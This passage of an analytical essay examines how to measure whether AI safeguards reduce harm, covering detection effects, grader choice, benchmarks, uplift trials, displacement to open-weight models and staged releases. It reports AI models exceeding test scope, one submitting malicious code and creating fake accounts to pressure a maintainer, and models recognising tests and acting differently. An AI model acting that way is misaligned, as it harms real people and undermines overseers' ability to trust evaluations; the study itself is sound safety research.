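The company could truthfully announce that harm per conversation had halved, although each attempt at misuse had become more likely to succeed. Most of the new users may have been asking for something harmless, such as recipes. Harms per attempt is the most relevant of the three rates for judging the safeguards, but it can also mislead. If strict account rules drove away 600 people whose attempts would have failed anyway, the success rate would double with no additional harm. The public has most reason to care about the total number of harms, which rose by half.

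In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. Counting incidents would therefore suggest that things had got worse, even though the share of organisations affected had not changed.

### When better monitoring raises the count

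A monitor can prevent harm and uncover it at the same time. Suppose a company's model contributes to 1,000 harms in a year and the company detects 10 percent of them. It then installs a better monitor, which allows it to stop 200 harms and to detect 30 percent of the rest. A year later it cuts the number of human reviewers, and both effects shrink:

| Year | Actual harms | Share detected | Recorded harms |
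|---|---|---|---|
| 1: old monitor | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2: new monitor | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| 3: new monitor, fewer reviewers | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

In the second year, actual harm falls by 20 percent but recorded harm rises by 140 percent. In the third, actual harm rises by 25 percent but recorded harm falls by 38 percent. Anyone who judged the monitor by the company's records would be wrong in both years about whether harm had risen or fallen.

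Recorded harm is actual harm multiplied by the share detected, so changes in the two add up when measured in log points. Between the first and second years, actual harm fell by 22 log points and the share detected rose by 110, so recorded harm rose by 88. A company that knows only the rise in recorded harm cannot work out how much actual harm or detection changed.

Anthropic's count of its own AI incidents rose because people looked harder. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August the company came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth case from seven months earlier, in January.

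Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no further cases as serious. This is good evidence that the count of four is nearly complete. It is not conclusive, because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and would have missed an incident that left none.

Searching old records with a new detector can also correct a trend. In the invented example, the company could run its new monitor on stored conversations from the first year. If it detected 30 percent of those harms too, it would find 300, and comparing that with 240 gives the true fall of 20 percent. This works only if the company kept the conversations and the monitor finds old and new misuse equally easily. Engineers usually build a monitor from misuse they already know about, and attackers change their methods once it is running, so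 the monitor may well detect a larger share of the old misuse than of the new and exaggerate the improvement.

### Changes of definition

The official Scottish list of causes of death grew from 109 causes in 1855 to 255 by 1949. Deaths from heart disease and cancer seemed to rise over this period, but *‘A confession of ignorance’* shows that a fall in deaths from "old age" and nervous diseases completely offset the increase. Doctors had apparently begun to give old people's deaths more specific names. The paper handles changes in the list by plotting each group of causes, looking for sudden jumps, and moving causes between groups until the series is smooth. This was possible because every death was still somewhere in the tables.

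Changing the definition of an AI incident can remove cases from the count. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations. They included only text-based systems, required much of the conversation to be public, and looked for harm to the organisation that deployed the system. In almost 90 percent of the cases, the main harm was damage to that organisation's reputation. They acknowledge that relying on public reports probably influenced this result. A researcher who started from harm to users would have kept different cases.

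The count of AI harms also depends on what is treated as one incident. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 test runs in which the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the episode, with four reports attached. A researcher could reasonably count the episode as one incident or as nine.

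### Graders, cutoffs and benchmarks

Testers see every response a model gives, so they don't have to worry about undiscovered cases. But a person or a program must still decide which responses count as successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on such testing and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

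They then gave eight commonly used graders the same responses from two Llama models under attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the grader and the model. All eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human reader judged harmful.

One grader scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. A company that switched from the first cutoff to the second between releases could report a 72 percent fall in attack success without changing its model.

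The choice of grader also affected which model looked safer. One grader put the attack success rate at 4.4 percent for Llama-2 and 1.9 percent for Llama-3, though that gap could be due to chance. Another put it at 3.5 percent for Llama-2 and 7.7 percent for Llama-3. The human reader found little difference between the models. The second grader had misclassified many refusals as harmful answers because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. With that grader, teaching a model to explain its refusals more fully might raise its measured attack success rate.

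Large differences in measured attack success are less likely to depend on the choice of grader. With all eight graders, an attack that disables refusal inside the model scored 58 to 91 points higher than one that only alters the request. The guard model that cut attack success from 74 to 3 percent on Vicuna would therefore probably still look effective with another grader, but a difference of two or three points between weaker safeguards might disappear or reverse.

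Benchmarks, which pair a standard set of test requests with a scoring method, disagree in similar ways. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored the responses to each of five benchmarks' requests with all five methods. For one set of requests, the benchmark's own method rated 97 percent of the responses unsafe, and another benchmark's rated 12 percent of them unsafe.

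Among the 13 models tested, the safest and least safe mostly kept their places whichever combination was used, but one model in the middle moved nine places. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to compare a model with a slightly different version of itself. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

A model's safety score can also depend on its scaffold, the software that divides its task into pieces and gives them to the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks. One scaffold, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, produced about one extra unsafe response for every 14 requests. A company that adopted it could see its safety score fall without changing any safeguards.

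The study also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model's relative safety would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. That range is too wide to show whether a single overall safety score is useless or fairly reliable, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* advises against basing release decisions on one.

### A replayed attack and models that recognise tests

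After the incident in July, UK AISI built simulated copies of the original test and ran several models through them. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested.

Better training could explain the lower rate. But the model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's news report on the two investigations, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

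An invented example shows how much test recognition could affect the measured improvement. Suppose an older model attacks in 40 of 100 test runs, and its output never mentions being tested. A newer model attacks in 10 of 100 runs, and its output mentions being tested in 70 of the 100. If the 10 attacks are spread evenly, the newer model attacks in 10 percent of runs with or without a mention, and recognising tests seems to make no difference. If all 10 attacks fall in the 30 runs without a mention, it attacks in 33 percent of those, and the improvement outside tests might be 7 points instead of 30. Comparing the two groups of runs would still be inconclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

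Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. A model that believed this might attack more in a test than in ordinary use.

Suspecting a simulation is a poor excuse for Mythos 5's attacks, because the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model gives up nothing by behaving well in a test.

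Some of the improvement in newer Claude models may well come from training, but nobody can credit training with all of it until testers vary how recognisable the test is. If the attack rate rose as the simulation became more convincing, models' recognition of the test would explain part of the fall in attacks. Such experiments are getting harder to run, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected before release.

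In September 2026, a summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

### What a usable register would record

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and similar crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. This also limits real-world evidence on whether safeguards reduce these crimes, because measuring a reduction requires knowing the starting level.

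A register of AI harms could fix much of this if each entry recorded more than a date and a description:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Date of the harm and date of its discovery | Late discoveries otherwise distort recent totals |
| How it came to light, and which monitors were running | Separates a rise in harm from a rise in detection |
| Number of people harmed, severity, and links between reports of one episode | Allows researchers to count episodes, people or reports consistently |
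| Users, conversations and known attempts in the same period | Allows anyone to calculate each rate |
| Model version, scaffold, safeguards running and those the harm got past | Connects the harm to a particular stack |
| Definition, grader and cutoff, with the evidence kept | Allows others to classify old cases by new rules |

When a definition changes, the register's staff should classify a year or so of cases under both the old and new rules. If the old rules give 200 cases and the new ones 260, researchers will know that a 30 percent jump at the changeover comes from the definition.

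Reporting would probably have to be compulsory, as it was for deaths, at least for a short list of serious harms. Williams and Scurrell note that current laws, such as the EU's AI Act, set high thresholds for what companies must report. Even if the law required it, companies could not report harms they had failed to notice, so the register would also need regular checks of random conversations that no monitor had flagged.

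If reviewers read 10,000 of 100 million unflagged conversations and find 3 that contributed to harm, the best estimate is that the monitors missed about 30,000. Repeating the check each year with the same rules would show whether missed harm was rising or falling, but with so few cases, only a very large change would be detectable. If the reviewers found none, the upper limit on the number missed would still be about 30,000, at 95 percent confidence. Random checks can therefore measure common harms such as fraud, but a misuse that happens five times a year would almost never appear in the sample.

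## Whether harm would have stayed low anyway

McKeown credited most of the fall in mortality to better food, which owed little to doctors. Serious harm from AI might likewise be low because few people attempt it, because AI adds little to what they could already do, or because society has other defences. Safeguards would then get credit for preventing harm that was unlikely even without them.

Harm would most plausibly have stayed low anyway for rare and difficult crimes, such as making a biological weapon. Many thousands of biologists already have the skills to grow viruses, and hardly any have used them to hurt anyone, so intent seems to be scarcer than knowledge. But the few people who do want to start an outbreak may not be biologists, and AI could help them a great deal. Hacking attempts, by contrast, are common, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked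 groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

Attackers also face defences that have nothing to do with AI models. Someone who gets accurate laboratory instructions from a model still needs a laboratory and materials. A hacker who can exploit a known software flaw will fail against any organisation that has installed the update that fixes it. Faster attacks can weaken these defences, though, by leaving less time to install updates.

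### Uplift studies

An uplift study tests how much AI adds to what people could already do by comparing their performance on a task with and without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define the uplift ratio as performance with AI divided by performance with ordinary tools such as search engines, so a ratio of 1 means that AI does not help. They point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, rarely includes this comparison. The testers usually stop once the harmful text appears, without checking what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

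Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

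Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions and no training in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, although they may still have had refusal training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that carries a gene into cells. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

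| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks, actual | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the cell-growing task could be due to chance, but people with language models tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

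This is the best evidence that AI adds little, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them. It cannot show that AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing uplift studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial does make an effect that large unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

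The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that people can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Safeguards did not seem to hinder them much, since 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve either research or weapons.

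Both studies used models of about the same age, so better models cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can learn only by practice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model's good answers to such questions do not give a novice the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

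The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had language models. In the DNA-assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical step may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

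Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Practical skill would still matter, because 17 of the 29 people who used the right pieces and method still failed.

### The most that safeguards can have prevented

A safeguard that only withholds a model's help cannot prevent more harm than that help would have caused. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain crime each year and 50 succeed with ordinary tools. With help from an unprotected model, 70 succeed, an uplift of 1.4. Perfect safeguards would deny that help to all 1,000 people but prevent only 20 crimes.

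For an uplift of *U*, such safeguards can prevent at most 1 − 1/*U* of the harm. This limit is 30 percent for an uplift of 1.42 and 80 percent for an uplift of 5. If the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 applied to real crimes, the limit would be between zero and 62 percent.

Task success is an imperfect measure of harm, however. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without. Under that assumption, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The forecast risk only about doubled despite the fivefold uplift in the laboratory, perhaps partly because it included accidental leaks. Even perfect safeguards could then remove only about 0.4 of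 the 0.7 percentage points, or 57 percent of the risk, rather than the 80 percent that the task results would suggest. These forecasts are opinions, and the same people had expected much more uplift than the actual trial found.

The limit also assumes that AI doesn't change how many people attempt the crime. If an unprotected model led another 500 people to try and 7 percent of them succeeded, there would be 105 crimes, and perfect safeguards could prevent 55 of them instead of 20. An uplift trial cannot measure this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

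Some safeguards can do more than withhold help. If a company's monitoring leads the police to someone who would have committed the crime even without AI, the company has prevented harm that does not count as uplift. The limit also does not apply to harm that a model causes without being asked, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test.

### A moving baseline

Models can become more dangerous while a safeguard is working. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training so that its open release would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

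Moonshot also tested a version trained without these removals. In the test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a model has three attempts to take control of software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score of the model's predecessor.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
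|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Hacking ability rose by 47.7 points between the two released models, but it would have risen by 57.2 points if the data had not been removed. The safeguard therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase, although someone who compared only the released models might conclude that it had failed. Similarly, breast cancer screening and treatment prevented more deaths than the recorded fall in mortality suggests, because the disease was becoming more common.

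The baseline changed because Moonshot AI trained the new model much more. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the stage after initial training. Maier reports that hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased.

A reduction of 9.5 points can seem small or large. The share of tasks the model solved fell by only about a tenth, but the share it failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Attackers can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, allowing six instead of three would raise the scores to about 99 and 96 percent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so both scores would probably rise more slowly.

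The test also cannot show how much each of Moonshot's two measures contributed to their combined effect of 9.5 points. Moonshot removed security material from the text used midway through training, and it removed security tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures.

### Displacement

Attackers who find Kimi K3.1 Pro inadequate can download a different model. Constantin reports that V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. If attackers always used the better of the two models, removing the data would have reduced the score available to them by 4.8 points, from 90.5 to 85.7 percent, which is about half the reduction in Kimi's own score.

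Users whom a closed model blocks may also turn to open-weight models. British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. How much a blocked user loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models are behind:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.
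- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- For hacking alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

The last figure is probably the most relevant to hackers, since a model can be good at coding or science and still be weak at attacks. With a gap of a few months, a safeguard on a closed model may only delay some harm. That delay is still useful if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws the closed model can already exploit.

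Displacement can make a company's records misleading. Suppose people cause 100 serious harms a year with one company's model, and a new classifier cuts this to 20. The effect on total harm depends on how many of the 80 blocked harms happen anyway with another model:

| Share of blocked harms that happen with another model | Harms on the company's model | Harms elsewhere | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
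| None | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Half | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 0% |

The company's own count falls by 80 percent in every case. Researchers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth from estimates of how far behind open-weight models are, because those estimates measure what blocked users could switch to, not how many switch. Casual misusers may give up, while skilled and determined misusers seem more likely to switch. To find out, researchers would have to count harms among victims, whichever model the attacker used, but current incident counts are too incomplete for that.

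Displacement also changes what an uplift study should compare. Hong and colleagues blocked language models for their internet-only group, which is a sensible way to measure what AI adds in total. A company that wants to know how much harm its own safeguards can prevent should compare its model with the best one that blocked users could get. As open-weight models improve, the uplift over that alternative may shrink and the company's safeguards may prevent less harm, even though people can do more damage than before.

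### Harms that have never happened

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used AI to cause a large disease outbreak. A record of zero does limit how high the risk can be. Suppose each of *n* comparable exposures, such as a year of use by one person, has the same independent chance *p* of causing the harm. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

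(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 people use a model for a year and none causes a serious harm, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000 per person per year. If the company then gives the model to 300,000 similar people, the record does not rule out 300 serious harms a year.

For a catastrophe that could affect the whole world, the natural unit of exposure is a year. After three years without one, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the annual risk. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few years. Lowering the limit to the forecasters' 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 comparable years without a catastrophe.

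Counting conversations instead of years does not solve this problem. Three billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the risk at one in a billion per conversation, which still allows an average of three catastrophes over the next three billion. More conversations without a catastrophe would lower the limit per conversation, but the limit on the average total over the same number of future conversations would still be three.

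The exposures must also be comparable. If models gave bad laboratory advice in the first two years and could really help an attacker only in the third, then only the third year counts. The upper limit is then 95 percent, which excludes almost nothing.

Even a very low limit does not show why the harm is rare. In each of the following invented cases, people cause an average of 0.01 catastrophes a year with the safeguards running. Nobody can cause one without AI's help, except in the second case.

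| Why the harm is rare | People who try each year | Share who get past the safeguards | Chance of success with AI's help | Catastrophes a year without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people try | 2 | 50% | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| AI adds nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000, the same as without AI | 0.01 |
| Other defences stop most attempts | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards stop nearly everyone | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

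The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97 percent in all four cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the record alone. Yet removing the safeguards would change nothing in the second case and cause ten catastrophes a year in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to estimate each of the middle columns separately. They can use monitoring to roughly count the people who try, attacks on the full stack of safeguards to estimate how many get past it, and uplift studies to measure how much AI improves their chances.

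## What staged releases and withheld safeguards could show

A developer that estimates attempts, breakthroughs and uplift separately has to multiply several uncertain numbers. It could also measure harm directly, by running a safeguard for some users but not others over the same period. Laboratory removal tests make a similar comparison, but the testers decide how to attack. In a staged release the requests come from real users, some of whom will look for a way round whatever blocks them.

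### Four ways to divide the users

In the simplest design, the company randomly assigns accounts to have a new safeguard or go without it. Each group should then contain similar numbers of students, programmers and criminals, and a new model or a news story should affect both groups equally. The difference in harm between the groups is the effect of adding the safeguard to the others already in place. The company should assign whole accounts because, if it assigned single conversations, a blocked user could keep starting new ones until one lacked the safeguard.

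A company can also release a safeguard to groups in random order until everyone has it, which statisticians call a stepped wedge. Suppose a safeguard halves harm while attacks are becoming more common. In these invented figures for harms per million accounts, "on" marks the groups that have the safeguard:

| Month | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
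| February | 6 (on) | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| March | 8 (on) | 8 (on) | 16 | 10.7 |
| April | 7 (on) | 7 (on) | 7 (on) | 7 |

The average rises slightly between January and March, so someone who saw only the company's total might conclude that the safeguard had failed. Comparing the groups within February or March shows that the safeguard halves harm. Because a lottery sets the dates in this panel comparison, nobody has to argue, as Cutler and Miller did for Philadelphia, that bribes and elections made the dates close to random.

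By April every group has the safeguard, so the company can no longer measure its effect. Drug trials run into the same problem. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) describes trials that end by offering the drug to patients who had gone without it. Researchers then have to use outside records to estimate how those patients would have fared without the drug, which requires assumptions they cannot fully test. A company can avoid this by keeping a small random group without the safeguard after everyone else has it.

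To study two safeguards together, the company can divide accounts into four groups that get neither safeguard, only A, only B or both.

| Design | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of accounts | The effect of adding one safeguard to the current stack | How attackers would respond if every account had it |
| Release in random order | The same effect, during the months of the release | Anything that changes after the last group joins |
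| Two safeguards crossed in four groups | Each safeguard's effect with and without the other | How either one interacts with the rest of the stack |
| A small group kept without the safeguard | Whether the effect lasts as attackers learn | Rare harms, unless the group is still fairly large |

### How many accounts it takes

Serious harms are rare, so the groups have to be large. Suppose that each month people cause 10 serious harms per million accounts, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 5. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, which means a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of accounts needed in each group is then approximately

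*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the harm rates without and with the safeguard, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 10 and 5 per million, *n* is about 4.7 million. With 9.4 million accounts split between the two groups, the company would expect only about 47 harms without the safeguard and 24 with it.

| What the company wants to detect | Harms per million accounts | Accounts in each group | Accounts in all |
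|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that halves a rare harm | 10 → 5 | 4.7 million | 9.4 million |
| A safeguard that cuts the same harm by a fifth | 10 → 8 | 35 million | 71 million |
| A safeguard that halves a common harm | 1,000 → 500 | 47,000 | 94,000 |
| A second safeguard that halves the remaining harm | 5 → 2.5 | 9.4 million | 19 million |
| The interaction between these two safeguards | 10, 5, 5 and 2.5 | 28 million | 113 million |

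The test in the last row needs twelve times as many accounts as the test in the first because an interaction is a difference between two differences. Safeguard B prevents 5 harms per million without A and 2.5 with A, so the interaction is 2.5 per million, half of B's effect without A. Chance also affects the counts in four groups instead of two. Few companies have the 113 million accounts required. Most could instead test whether B still helps when A is running, which takes 19 million accounts and is what they need to know before paying for B.

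A longer experiment needs fewer accounts. About 1.2 million accounts in each group would produce as many harms in four months as 4.7 million would in one month, although attackers would also have more time to adapt. If the company finds only one harm in ten, a one-month experiment needs 47 million accounts in each group. The people who look for harms should not know which group an account belongs to, or they may search one group more thoroughly.

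### Measuring blocked attempts instead

A company can test a safeguard by counting the harmful answers that reach users in the groups with and without it, with reviewers judging samples from each. Companies may prefer to count blocked attempts, which are far more common than harms, but the safeguard blocks nothing in the group without it, so this count can't be compared between groups. If the safeguard cut harmful answers from 1,000 to 500 per million accounts, 47,000 accounts in each group would be enough to detect the reduction.

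The company loses the connection to harm. Suppose 990 of those 1,000 answers go to people who are just curious, and 10 go to people who use them to hurt someone. A safeguard that blocks 500 of the answers to curious people and none of the other 10 would halve the number of harmful answers but prevent no harm. This is quite plausible, because people with a serious plan are more likely to keep rephrasing a request until it works. Repeated tries also distort the counts, since one user who tries twenty wordings can add nineteen blocks and still get the answer.

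A very large company could measure both harmful answers and actual harms in one big experiment, then use harmful answers to estimate actual harms in later, smaller ones. It would have to repeat the big experiment from time to time, because the relationship between harmful answers and actual harms could change as attackers learn.

### Emergency changes on Facebook

A well-randomised experiment can still mislead if the company changes its product while the experiment is running. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, researchers working with Meta gave a random group of Facebook users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The comparison group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed.

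During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to that feed to limit false claims about the presidential election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election on 3 November.

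The period from 3 November covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and did not affect the newest-first feed, then by a rough calculation Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by about 32 percent instead of 41. Bagchi and colleagues say only that the changes may account for a considerable part of the difference. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election falsehoods may have affected the later figures.

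Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter from the original researchers. In their 2023 paper, Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison is still a fair measure of the two feeds that people had that autumn, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary year.

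A newer study from the same project had a related problem. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher, the experiment spent three months removing posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of its nearly 16,000 volunteers. That half's exposure to such sources fell by about 70 percent, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims, changed. Both groups were also under the emergency measures, and the removals affected only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding one more measure to an unusually strict set.

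An AI company is just as likely to make emergency changes during an experiment, because new attacks will keep appearing while it runs. The company should record the date of every change and which groups received it, so that researchers can analyse the periods before and after separately. Outsiders still do not know exactly when Meta made most of its 63 changes.

### Measures introduced days apart

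Without randomly assigned groups, researchers have to separate the effects of measures by their dates, and in March 2020 governments introduced measures very close together. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied five kinds of measure in 11 countries, from advice on social distancing to full lockdown. They worked backwards from deaths to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. They estimated that it fell from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66, or by 82 percent.

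Flaxman and colleagues credited lockdown with cutting transmission by 81 percent, with a range of 75 to 87. They wrote that the other measures came too close together for the model to estimate their separate effects. The data probably could not have separated lockdown from the rest much better. Two measures that each cut transmission by about 58 percent have about the same combined effect as a single measure that cuts it by 82 percent (0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.18). If governments introduced the two measures a few days apart, and deaths followed infections by several weeks, the death counts would look almost the same as if they had introduced the single measure.

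The model's assumptions therefore strongly influenced which measure got the credit. The reproduction number in the model could change only on a day when a measure began, so if people gradually started staying at home on their own, the model attributed the effect to a government measure. Each measure also had the same relative effect in every country, except the last one, usually lockdown, whose effect could vary by country.

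*The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) challenged the result, using Sweden as its main example. Sweden never had a lockdown, but transmission fell there too. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* explains that the model attributed Sweden's fall to a different measure, one that had seemed almost useless in the other ten countries. This was probably because it was Sweden's last measure, so the model could give it a large effect there without changing the results elsewhere.

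Soltesz and colleagues make the stronger argument about individual measures, though they did not show that lockdowns failed. The fall in transmission is well supported, since separate studies of France and Germany used other data and found reproduction numbers close to those in the model. It is less certain how much of the fall was due to government measures as a whole. Flaxman and colleagues calculated that the measures together prevented about 3.1 million deaths, but they compared the actual epidemic with one in which nobody changed their behaviour, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

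A company that ships three safeguards in one week and learns of most harms a month later will have the same difficulty telling which safeguard reduced harm. It could release them to different random groups, or wait longer between releases than harms usually take to come to light.

### The restrictions on Grok

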